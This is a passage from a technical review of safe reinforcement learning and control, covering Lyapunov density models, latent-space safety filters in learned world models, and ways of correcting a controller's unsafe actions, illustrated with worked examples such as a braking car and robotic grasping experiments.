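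During operation, a planner samples random actions, discards those with $G > -\log c$, and takes the remaining action with the highest reward under a learned dynamics model. If it discards them all, the policy $\pi$ takes over as a backup.

In two of the three experiments, the training data also contained information about failure. Where an episode had ended early, Kang and colleagues replaced the flow's density with a value lower than any the flow assigned to the logged data. In those experiments, $G$ therefore reflects failure labels as well as density.

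### Experiments

The three simulated tasks were moving a one-legged hopping robot to a target position, landing a spacecraft on a chosen pad, and using insulin to keep a diabetic patient's blood glucose near a set level.

| Task | State variables | Action variables | Logged transitions | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 | 3 | 8.5 million | Trained controller with added noise |
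| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 1.65 million | Trained controller with added noise |
| SimGlucose | 2 | 1 | 1 million | Conventional feedback controller |

Kang and colleagues compared four versions of the same planner, running each with five random seeds. One used the Lyapunov density model as its constraint, one used the flow's density, one used the disagreement among five learned dynamics models, and one had no constraint.

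The planner without a constraint rarely succeeded, because it chose actions for which the dynamics model was wrong. The density and ensemble constraints did better, and the Lyapunov density model earned the highest reward in all three tasks, both at each method's best threshold and in total over all thresholds. The total is more informative, since an engineer may not know the best threshold in advance.

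The density threshold sets a trade-off between avoiding failures and completing the task. With a low threshold, the hopper exploited errors in the model and fell over. With a medium threshold, it hopped to the target. With a high threshold, it stayed close to the data by standing still and did not complete the task.

Two details of the set-up favour the Lyapunov density model. All planners looked only one step ahead, the shortest possible horizon, so the density constraint ignored later consequences. The experiments do not show how much of the gap a ten-step plan would have closed. The density baseline also scored actions with the flow itself, apparently without the failure labels, so some of the difference may come from the labels rather than the backup.

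### Errors and the discount

A trained $\hat G$ has errors, and Kang and colleagues bound their effect in Proposition 8.5. If the controller takes an action with $\hat G(x_0,u_0) \le -\log c$, then for every later time $t$ there is a sequence of actions with

$$\log P(x_t,u_t) \ \ge\ \gamma^{-t}\left[\log c - \frac{R\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{ls}}\,e^{\epsilon_p}}{c\,(1-\gamma)}\right] - \epsilon_p .$$

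Here $\epsilon_p$ is the largest error in the learned log-density, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ls}}$ is the network's average error in fitting its training targets. The *recoverability* $R$ is the largest factor by which the density can rise from any pair in the data to a later pair the system can reach from it. If $R$ is small, a system that enters a rare region cannot return to a common one.

The factor $\gamma^{-t}$ appears because the discounted $G$ multiplies the negative log density $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. This moves it towards zero, the value for a density of 1, so low densities further ahead count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a density of 0.01 seven steps ahead passes a threshold of 0.1. Even without any training error, the bound for that threshold guarantees only that the density is at least 0.0014 after 10 steps and about 6 × 10⁻⁹ after 20.

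Each new action that passes the test restarts the guarantee. However, the next pair can have a value as high as $G/\gamma$, so the discounted set is no longer invariant and there may be no action that passes. Kang and colleagues used no discount for the hopper and the lunar lander, and $\gamma = 0.9$ for glucose. They also give a bound without the discount factor for systems in which the density and $G$ are nearly equal after some number of steps.

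Training errors also weaken the bound quickly. If the density model is perfect, $\gamma = 0.99$, $c = 0.1$, and recoverability has its smallest possible value, $R = 1$, then an average fitting error of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed density from 0.1 to 0.0000045 before the first step.

The proposition also relies on an earlier bound of $R\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{ls}}/(1-\gamma)$ on the average error of $\hat G$ after long training, and this bound does not hold as printed. Suppose one pair makes up 99% of the log and always leads to a second pair, which makes up the other 1% and repeats forever. The density never rises, so $R = 1$. If the network fits the rare pair with an error of $\delta$, its average fitting error is only $0.01\delta$, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is $0.1\delta$. But the backup passes the error on to the common pair, so the average error of $\hat G$ becomes about $0.9\delta$.

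The mistake is that the proof needs a limit on how much rarer later pairs can become, but $R$ limits how much more common they can become. A corrected bound would have to measure how well the log covers the states the system can reach. The theorem about an exact $G$ does not depend on this bound.

### The same backup with a constraint function

The optimal safety value function of Yu and colleagues satisfies the same kind of recursion, with the constraint function $g$ in place of the negative log density. The Lyapunov density model can therefore be read as a reachability value function for an artificial constraint, $P(x,u) \ge c$.

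| | Lyapunov density model | Safety value function |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a single step | $-\log P(x,u)$ | $g(x)$ |
| Threshold | $-\log c$, for any density $c$ | 0 |
| Exact solution describes | Where the system can stay at density $c$ or above | The feasible set |
| Required information | Logged transitions | Transitions and the value of $g$ in each state |

A density model doesn't require measuring the constraints, and one training run gives a set for every threshold. However, the safety value function describes the set an engineer usually wants.

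Both recursions cause difficulties for reinforcement learning, because without a discount they have more than one solution. For example, a constant larger than every value of $g$ also satisfies the recursion for $V^*$. An overestimate on a loop of states can therefore sustain itself. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version that has exactly one solution:

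$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \max\{g(x),\ \min_u V(f(x,u))\}.$$

The solution approaches $V^*$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but a smaller $\gamma$ can cause false acceptances. For the car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, $V^* = 10$. With steps of 0.1 s and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value is about 5, and the car is correctly rejected. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is about −16, so the car is accepted with an apparent margin of 16 metres even though it is certain to crash.

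El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) try to keep a unique solution without this distortion. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, they multiply the constraint function by a factor that decays with time. This changes the function's size but not its sign, so the boundary at zero does not move. The same idea would work for a density if an engineer fixed $c$ before training and discounted $\log c - \log P$ instead of $-\log P$. But over an infinite horizon, the margins of later steps shrink towards zero, so the discounted value would be zero throughout the accepted set. Small errors in a trained network could then move the boundary a long way.

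In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) change the training target to the worst constraint value over a random number of recorded steps, and only sometimes include the network's own estimate of what follows. On simulated and real humanoid robots, networks trained this way located the boundary and estimated the safety margin more accurately than those trained on one-step targets. The method needs recordings of the policy it evaluates, and it learns that policy's feasible set rather than the largest one.

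The backup can also protect things other than physical safety. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rule out actions that would undo a completed part of a task, such as dropping an item the robot has just picked up.

### When staying near the data is safe

For deterministic dynamics and an exact $G$, a Lyapunov density model guarantees that the system can stay near the data. Kang and colleagues designed it to keep learned models reliable, and they describe physical safety as a separate purpose. Suppose a car has to stay at least one metre from the wall, but drivers in the logged data often parked half a metre away. A car parked there is in a dense region and can stay there forever, so the model accepts its position even though it violates the limit.

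The guarantee extends to the limits if every pair with density at least $c$ satisfies them. The accepted states then form a control-invariant set inside the constraint set, so all of them are feasible. This requires less of the dense states than a plain density threshold does, since they only need to satisfy the limits at that moment. For example, if many recordings end with a car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, a density threshold may accept that state. An exact Lyapunov density model rejects it, because whatever the driver does next leads to states that are missing from the log. A trained model can reject it only if the conservative penalty works well there, since no logged transition shows what follows. The trained model also inherits the flow's likelihood failures.

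*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the idea to a transformer trained on logged data to control a robot. Before each episode, the transformer generates several imagined trajectories. The method compares them by their least likely moment, selects the trajectory where that moment is most likely, and uses part of it as a prompt for more imagined trajectories. From these it picks the segment along which the Lyapunov condition holds most often and uses it as the prompt for the real episode, without changing the transformer's parameters.

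Han and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated navigation and pushing tasks with hazards. When they added it to a transformer trained with cost information, the cost of violations fell in nine tasks and rose in three. The number of tasks within the cost budget rose from three to nine, and the average reward stayed about the same. The method also reduced costs in most tasks for a transformer trained without cost information. They attribute this to the data, in which expert demonstrations concentrate in safe regions, and list the method's reliance on density as a limitation.

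Their version also allows random transitions, requiring only that the *expected* value of $G$ does not rise, apart from a discount. This does not guarantee invariance. If the threshold is 3 and the next value is 1 or 5 with equal probability, the expected value is 3, but the system leaves the set half the time. Random dynamics require a condition on all possible next states, or a limit on the probability of leaving.

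Other methods keep robots near their data without an invariant set. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) corrects a controller's actions using camera images and explicitly offers no guarantee of control invariance. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, predict future latent states and adjust the robot's actions to keep them close to expert demonstrations. This improved robustness in their experiments, but because the predictions cover a limited horizon, the robot can still enter a trap like the one on the number line.

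In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested which measure of familiarity works best with this kind of backup. They trained a latent model of a simulated car on 1,000 trajectories that never entered the forbidden region, then compared the learned sets with a grid solution.

| Measure of familiarity | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
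|---|---|---|
| Flow density of the latent state | 44% | 1% |
| Flow density of the latent state and action | 13% | 2% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble of models | 5% | 7% |

The density of the state alone did poorly because the learned model tends to predict a familiar next state even after an unfamiliar action. This supports Kang and colleagues' choice to model states and actions together, although the ensemble made fewer false acceptances than either density.

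A second task shows the value of failure data. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top block falling off the bottom one. It failed in 41% of attempts without a filter and in 28% with a filter that had learned only from successes. Filters that avoided both known failures and unfamiliar situations lowered the failure rate to 24% using flow density and 20% using the ensemble, but left 10% and 8% of attempts unfinished, respectively.

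## Safe sets computed inside learned world models

To compute a feasible set, an algorithm needs a way to predict what follows each action and a way to identify states that break a limit. Nobody can write either as a formula if the limit is "do not spill the sweets" and the controller receives only camera images. A *world model*, a generative model that predicts what follows each action, can replace the dynamics equations, and a classifier trained on labelled images can replace the constraint function. An algorithm can then learn the safety value function from the world model's generated trajectories, usually called imagined trajectories, so the robot takes no further risks during this stage of training.

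### Latent Safety Filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced this method under the name Latent Safety Filters. It has five steps:

1. The robot records images and actions from successful runs, random movements and failures. From these the world model learns an encoder, which turns each new image into a code $z$, and a transition model, which predicts the next code $z'$ from $z$ and an action $a$.
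2. A person or a simulator labels each recorded image as a failure or not. A classifier $\ell(z)$, called the *failure margin*, learns to be positive for safe codes and negative for failures.
3. Reinforcement learning fits a value function $V(z)$ to the discounted reachability backup of Fisac and colleagues, with discount factor $\gamma$. The failure margin replaces the constraint function, imagined codes replace real states, and the sign is reversed so that positive values are safe.
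4. The same training produces a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest value and serves as the backup policy.
5. During operation, the world model predicts the code that would follow the proposed action. If its value exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

Imagined trajectories start from the code of a recorded image, because an arbitrary code may not correspond to any image. In the simplest experiment, they also end after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data.

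The classifier learns only the constraint set, because people label failures they can see. From this set, the backup approximates the feasible set of the imagined system rather than the real one. In one simulated run, a robot knocked over two blocks. Among images taken every seven steps, the classifier flagged only the one at step 28, when the blocks were down. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

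### A car, three blocks and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed around a circular obstacle, for which a grid computation gives the true feasible set. They trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random steering. The filter wrongly accepted 0.3% of all states and wrongly rejected 2.1%. A filter learned by the same algorithm with access to the car's true position wrongly accepted 1.1% and wrongly rejected 0.8%. From 250 feasible starting states, the image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle in 240 cases and the policy with the true state in 246. Working from images therefore made performance only slightly worse, at least when the data covered the whole task. When the data contained no right turns, the filter rejected states from which only a right turn could avoid a collision.

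In the second task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a simple collision constraint would not work. The task controller already received a penalty for toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, which estimates the risk of a violation and intervenes when that estimate exceeds a chosen level.

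| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk level 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk level 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter prevented nearly half of the failures without stopping the robot from finishing. A failure rate of one in five is still high, and with 50 attempts per row, the difference between 20% and 22% is a single attempt, which is too small to be meaningful.

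The hardware task was to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 trajectories, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were safe grasps and 150 were spills. To get a reliably bad controller, they trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. With an unsealed bag, this controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one Skittle fell out. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

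The filter also prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, none of which were in the training data. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the pretrained image encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the familiar ones, but that the transition model could not predict how differently they move. This kind of failure is hard to detect because a bag that looks familiar gives no warning that the predictions are wrong.

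### Why a classifier makes a poor failure margin

The value function inherits the classifier's flat output and sudden jump, which already cause problems for planners that follow gradients. For the car in front of the wall, suppose the margin is 1 before a collision and −1 after it. Without a discount, the value function is then 1 for every feasible state and −1 for every infeasible one. At 20 m/s, the value is 1 at both 41 and 400 metres from the wall, but −1 at 39 metres. If the margin is instead the distance to the wall, the values at 41, 400 and 39 metres are 1, 360 and −1.

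Flat values are good enough for a filter that switches to the safety policy at the last moment. They are useless for one that corrects actions gradually, by choosing the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$V(z') \ge \alpha V(z).$$

With the distance margin, $\alpha = 0.9$ and steps of 0.1 s, the car may coast at 20 m/s until it is 60 metres from the wall. At 50 metres it must brake at about 2.5 m/s², half its maximum. With the classifier margin, coasting passes the test until the car is about to leave the feasible set, and then only full braking passes.

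Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, relate the two functions through their Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest rate at which it can change with distance. If one step of the dynamics stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor $L_f$, and $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

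A smooth margin therefore gives a smooth value function. The paper also presents the theorem as proof that a smooth value function needs a smooth margin, but an upper bound cannot show that. The evidence for that claim comes from examples such as the car and from the experiments. The theorem's condition on $\gamma$ is also restrictive. For the braking car with 0.1 s steps, $L_f$ is about 1.05, so $\gamma$ must be below about 0.95. Heavy discounting can itself cause false acceptances.

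The proposed fix, LatentCBF, needs no additional labels. It trains the margin to give safe codes higher values than failed ones. A penalty keeps the margin's slope close to a chosen value along straight lines between the two groups, and a classification loss keeps the zero level at the edge of the constraint set.

Another problem was that earlier filters learned $V$ only from trajectories of the safety policy, which might never touch the bag, but were then used to evaluate the actions of a controller trying to lift it. To address this, LatentCBF takes half of its imagined trajectories from a task controller.

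In a simulated driving task, the penalty cut the margin's largest jump within a run from 1.2 to 0.17 on average. Gradual correction changed the steering 45% less than switching did with the smooth margin, and 13% less with the classifier margin. These percentages slightly overstate the smooth margin's advantage, because the switching filter made larger corrections with it than with the classifier margin. The gradual filter's average correction was 1.1 with the smooth margin and 1.3 with the classifier margin.

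The results with the bag of Skittles are more convincing. The table averages three starting positions with 20 trials each.

| Filter | Failure margin | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | Smooth | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual | Classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual | Smooth | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter stopped all the spills but did not raise the success rate, because the robot stood still instead. Neither the smooth margin nor the gradual correction helped on its own. The mixed training data also mattered. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe movement, the gradual filter spilled in 20% of trials when trained only on data from the safety policy.

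### False confidence in unfamiliar states

A world model can predict a safe outcome because its training data contains no examples of the dangerous one. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data in which a car never enters a forbidden rectangle. When they simulated the car driving in, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe position elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the rectangle as safe.

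Their filter, UNISafe, treats unreliable predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next code, and a number $u$ measures how much their predictions disagree beyond the randomness that each network expects. The failure margin becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(\epsilon_u - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. It is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\epsilon_u$. The backup then also excludes states from which the robot cannot avoid an unfamiliar transition.

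The threshold is set using held-out recordings so that familiar transitions rarely exceed it. Like a density quantile, this limits false alarms but not missed hazards. In the simulated car task with a known grid solution, raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states accepted from 5% to 57%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states rejected from 7% to 15%.

In the simulated block-pulling task, UNISafe failed in 20% of attempts, compared with 30% for a Latent Safety Filter without the uncertainty term. UNISafe overrode 38% of the controller's actions, while the Latent Safety Filter overrode 7%. Two offline reinforcement learning methods that lower the value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty failed in 33% and 41% of attempts. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled a real Jenga tower, and fewer towers fell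 with UNISafe than with the Latent Safety Filter.

Ensemble disagreement reveals only errors that the networks do not share. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on ordinary driving and then added a slippery zone in which the simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's predictions were wrong, but its disagreement stayed low throughout, and the car hit an obstacle under UNISafe. It also did so under the original Latent Safety Filter and under a filter that adapts its threshold by checking whether the value function is consistent with its own training targets. That check can miss model errors because a value function can be consistent with a wrong model.

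Cao and Bansal measure the error directly instead. After each step, their filter compares the predicted code with the code of the image that arrived. Recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value it can find within that radius. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, the lowest value fell and the filter steered away in time. They also report fewer failures on a robot arm. The method can only react to an error after it has occurred, so a single irreversible step into new conditions could still defeat it. The filter therefore starts with the largest permitted radius and reduces it as evidence accumulates.

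### Limits chosen during operation

A Latent Safety Filter learns one fixed set of limits, so new limits require a new value function. The filter in *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead also takes an image of the situation to avoid as input. For example, a user might supply a photograph of sweets on one part of a table, and the robot must then keep the sweets out of that area while it sweeps.

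The failure margin is the negative cosine similarity between the current code and the code of the user's image. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the log and treats each as the forbidden outcome. Raw codes work badly because two images can be similar in ways unrelated to the limit. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network on labelled pairs to bring out the relevant similarity, such as the distance between the objects' positions.

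In simulated driving, the filter accepted 8% of unsafe states on average over 50 forbidden positions, compared with 48% without the similarity network. A filter trained for a single position accepted 4%, so making the filter adjustable reduces its accuracy somewhat. On a real robot arm, one adjustable filter detected a forbidden area that lay between two training areas, while three fixed filters, each trained on its own area, missed it. The method works only for images like those in the world model's training data, and it needs detailed labels of how similar situations are to each other.

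### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

All these filters need recorded failures to learn known hazards, and a plant's operators may have none. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues) uses only safe demonstrations, which must not pass through any infeasible state.

An autoencoder compresses the images, and a second network learns the dynamics of the codes. The barrier function $B$ is then trained to be positive on demonstrated states, to be negative on unsafe ones, and not to fall too quickly along the demonstrations. The data contain no unsafe states, so the method generates them. It first learns which actions the demonstrators tended to take in each state. It then samples random actions, keeps the unlikely ones, simulates each for one step and labels the resulting state unsafe.

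This method learns a region around the demonstrations rather than the feasible set, and how unlikely a state is in the demonstrations is a poor measure of whether it is unsafe. For example, if the demonstrations come from a timid driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², the method treats harder braking as unlikely and would label the slower, safer state that follows as unsafe.

The filter nevertheless worked well in two simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of time spent in collision or outside the room for this filter and two alternatives. The first alternative, shown at its strictest setting, allows only actions the demonstrators were likely to take. The second, shown at its best setting, limits disagreement within an ensemble.

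| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Likely actions only | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The barrier function also changed the controller's actions much less than the filter that allows only likely actions. However, both environments were simple and the demonstrations covered them well. In the harder block-pulling task of Seo and colleagues, a filter that learned from successes alone failed more often than UNISafe, which also learned from failures.

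### A barrier inside the planner

A planner can also impose the safety condition while it searches for actions, instead of having a filter correct them afterwards. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) does this for a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals among hazards, using lidar-like distance readings instead of a camera. A network learns to predict the distance to the nearest hazard from the code, and subtracting a safety buffer gives the barrier $h$. Distance readings thus provide the smooth margin that LatentCBF has to construct from labels. This barrier describes the constraint set with a buffer, not the feasible set.

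The barrier's value may fall by at most 5% at each step of the plan. The planner replaces the world model and the barrier with linear approximations around the current plan, solves the simpler problem and repeats. This procedure finds only a local optimum, so it starts from the best of a modest number of random plans.

In the main comparison, the new planner ended 21% of episodes in a violation, compared with 25% for each of two planners that use only random sampling and had the same computing time. The difference is not statistically significant, and it disappears when all six trained models are included. However, the new planner collected more reward with longer horizons. It failed in 58% of episodes when it did not start from the random plans.

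The barrier predicted violations better than it prevented them. A violation followed within the planning horizon in 0.04% of steps when the plan satisfied the barrier throughout, compared with 3% when it did not. Between 93% and 98% of violations came after a plan that had failed this test. The planner carried out such plans anyway because it had no backup policy. Enlarging the buffer did not always reduce violations. On the easier course, increasing it from 0 to 0.5 metres cut violations from 57% to 7%. On a more crowded course, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a small buffer, then rose to 43% with the largest, which often left no acceptable plan nearby.

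### From imagined to real safety

Even solving the backup exactly would guarantee safety only in the world model, and only against what the classifier counts as failure. Nakamura and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the trained filter, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

Safety carries over to the real system if the world model's error has a known bound. Suppose the predicted code is never further than $e$ from the code of the next real image, and a barrier function $B$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. If the controller takes only actions for which the predicted code satisfies

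$$B(z') \ge L e,$$

then the real next code satisfies $B \ge 0$. If every code with $B \ge 0$ has such an action, and no failed state has a code with $B \ge 0$, the induction for control-invariant sets applies and the real system never fails. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* proved a result of this kind, which Mootz and colleagues describe as requiring a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics.

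The formula is another reason to avoid using classifiers as margins. If $B$ rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, then $L = 200$, and an error of 0.05 requires a margin of 10. Since $B$ never exceeds 1, the controller would have to reject every action. With $L = 1$, the same error requires a margin of 0.05.

Finding $e$ is difficult because it has to cover every state and action the robot will encounter, while engineers can measure errors only on recorded transitions. The stiffer M&M's bags and the slippery zone both increased the error beyond anything in the training data. Cao and Bansal's running estimate helps, but their theorem limits how often the error exceeds the estimated radius, not how often the robot fails. *From Points to Sets* (2026) also replaces the single predicted code with a set of possible codes and requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst of them, which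 protects the robot only if the set contains the true code.

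## Checking and correcting the controller's actions

A safety filter puts a learned safe set to use. At each step it predicts the state to which the controller's proposed action would lead, tests whether that state is in the learned set $S$, and either passes the action on or replaces it. In state $x$, the filter allows the actions

$$\mathcal{A}_S(x) = \{u : f(x,u) \in S\}.$$

When no model of the dynamics is available, a learned function of state and action, such as a Lyapunov density model, can replace both the prediction of where an action leads and the test of whether that state is in the safe set.

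Suppose the braking car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the filter acts every 0.5 s. The controller proposes coasting, which would bring the car to 35 metres at the same speed. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 metres, so an exact filter rejects the action, although the car could still stop from where it is now. If the car instead brakes at a constant rate $a$, it will be $35 + a/8$ metres from the wall at a speed of $20 - a/2$. To satisfy $d \ge v^2/10$, $a$ must be at least about 2.42 m/s². The filter can choose any rate from 2.42 to 5 m/s², and filters differ mainly in how they make this choice.

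### Switching to a backup policy

The simplest filter switches to a backup policy, which for the car might be full braking, when a test finds that this policy could no longer save the system after the proposed action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two such tests. The first computes a learned safety value in a single pass through a network. The second simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and accepts the action only if the simulation reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed time. The simulation takes more computation, but its result depends only on the accuracy of the simulator, not on that of a learned set.

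If the dynamics are unknown, the simulation has to allow for model error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn a model that also estimates its uncertainty. The controller keeps control only while the backup policy could, with high probability, return the system to a small invariant set within $N$ steps. Engineers must supply the backup policy and the invariant set in advance. The risks of each step add up, so a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps allows only 0.001% per step.

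A weak backup policy makes the filter restrictive. If the policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the filter intervenes 80 metres from the wall instead of 40. Switching is also abrupt, since full braking replaces coasting where braking at 2.42 m/s² would have been enough. The controller may then speed up again and trigger another intervention. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes this oscillation, known as chattering, as a common result of designing the controller without regard to the filter.

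*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared replacement with projection and with restricting the controller to safe actions from the outset. All three kept a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor safe, and replacement, despite its crudeness, performed best on average over five learning algorithms. In both tasks the aim was to hold the system near a resting point, where safe actions also tend to be useful, so the ranking may not carry over to a car that has to arrive quickly.

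### Resampling from the policy

If a policy chooses actions at random, the controller can replace an unsafe action by sampling again. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), the controller resamples until a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of each action, accepts one. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) samples a fixed number of actions, discards the unsafe ones and chooses among the rest, weighted by their probabilities under the policy. Resampling needs no backup policy, optimiser or dynamics model, and the replacement is an action that the policy might have chosen anyway.

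The number of draws resampling needs depends on how often the policy proposes a safe action. Suppose the car's policy draws braking rates from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s². At 45 metres and 20 m/s, the minimum safe braking rate is 2.42 m/s², and the filter needs about 129 draws on average to reach it. At 42 metres, the minimum rises to 3.95 m/s², which takes about 25,000 draws. A run of unsafe draws also doesn't show whether safe actions are rare or don't exist.

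Repeated draws also make the critic's errors more dangerous, because each draw is another chance for it to accept an unsafe action. If it accepts a random 1% of unsafe actions, the first accepted action at 45 metres is unsafe 56% of the time.

### Projecting to the nearest allowed action

Projection replaces $u$ with the closest allowed action,

$$\tilde u = \arg\min_{u' \in \mathcal{A}_S(x)} \|u' - u\|^2.$$

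It needs a meaningful distance between actions and a description of $\mathcal{A}_S(x)$ that an optimiser can handle. If this set is convex, the solution is unique. The filter generally has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, but for a single linear constraint $a^\top u + b \ge 0$ there is a formula:

$$\tilde u = u + a\,\frac{\max\{0,\, -(a^\top u + b)\}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) design a filter for a four-legged robot so that this formula applies. The filter predicts a backup manoeuvre that brings the robot to rest, and checks 120 obstacle distances at each of 20 future moments, giving 2,400 conditions. It combines these and a few other conditions into one number, using a smooth function whose value never exceeds the smallest safety margin. Keeping that number non-negative requires only one linear constraint on the robot's command. On two real navigation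 courses, the robot succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of runs.

Correcting an action as little as possible can make the largest correction necessary later. For the car, projection selects 2.42 m/s², which puts the car at 35.3 metres and 18.8 m/s, on the boundary of the feasible set. From there, only full braking keeps the car safe, and a slightly slippery road would cause a crash.

### Planning several steps into the set

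A *predictive safety filter* looks for a plan that respects the limits for $N$ steps, ends in a terminal safe set and has a first action as close as possible to the proposed one. If such a plan can start with the proposed action itself, the filter leaves that action unchanged. For the car, the terminal set can again be a standstill in front of the wall. With nine steps of 0.5 s, no such plan can start with coasting at 45 metres, but one can start with braking at 2.42 m/s². For other systems, *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) suggests using the area around a stable resting point, or any conservative set with a known safe controller, as the terminal set.

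The filter can also fall back on its last plan. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that searches for a plan with $N-1$ steps when it finds no new $N$-step plan. If the model is exact, this shorter plan must exist, because the remaining steps of the old plan form one. If the filter keeps failing to find an $N$-step plan, the horizon shrinks until the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

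When the model is inexact, the plan has to keep some distance from the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits more for later steps because prediction errors accumulate. In their example, a controller learns to swing a pendulum upright without going more than 5° past the top, and every plan must be able to return the pendulum to near its hanging position. They shrink the limits by 2% one step ahead and the terminal set by 38% at step 20. In simulation, the controller learned the swing in eight attempts without a violation. Their theorem guarantees safety with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough. They set the amount of tightening by simulation.

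This filter has the most requirements of the four. It needs a model with a bounded error, a sound terminal set and a solver that finishes within each step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that small deviations from the model can make the filter fail, and add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution. This second problem lets the plan break the tightened limits for a penalty and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) reports that the filter can also fail when the predictions of several learned models diverge, because there may be no plan that keeps all of them within the limits.

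### When no action is allowed

Suppose the learned set is based on braking at 6 m/s², but the real car manages only 5. The boundary of the set is $d = v^2/12$, which requires 33.3 metres at 20 m/s. Even if the filter predicts each step correctly, it now accepts coasting at 45 metres, because the next state, 35 metres at 20 m/s, is in the learned set, although no action is safe from that state.

The error is not immediately apparent, because at 35 metres the filter still accepts actions that brake at 4.93 m/s² or more. Full braking brings the car to 25.6 metres at 17.5 m/s, just inside the learned set, which requires 25.5 metres at that speed. Another step of full braking would bring it to 17.5 metres at 15 m/s, where the set requires 18.75 metres. Every action now leads outside the set, so $\mathcal{A}_S(x)$ is empty one second after the filter accepted coasting. The car hits the wall at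 about 7 m/s.

If $\mathcal{A}_S(x)$ is empty, resampling never ends and projection has no solution. A backup policy still produces an action, but that action is not guaranteed to be safe. Control invariance means that $\mathcal{A}_S(x)$ is never empty for $x$ in $S$, so a filter is well defined throughout $S$ only if $S is control-invariant under the real dynamics. The set $d \ge v^2/12$ is control-invariant for a car with better brakes, but not for the car being controlled. Proving invariance for a trained network is a separate problem, so practical filters need a response for when invariance fails.

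### Margins and stored plans

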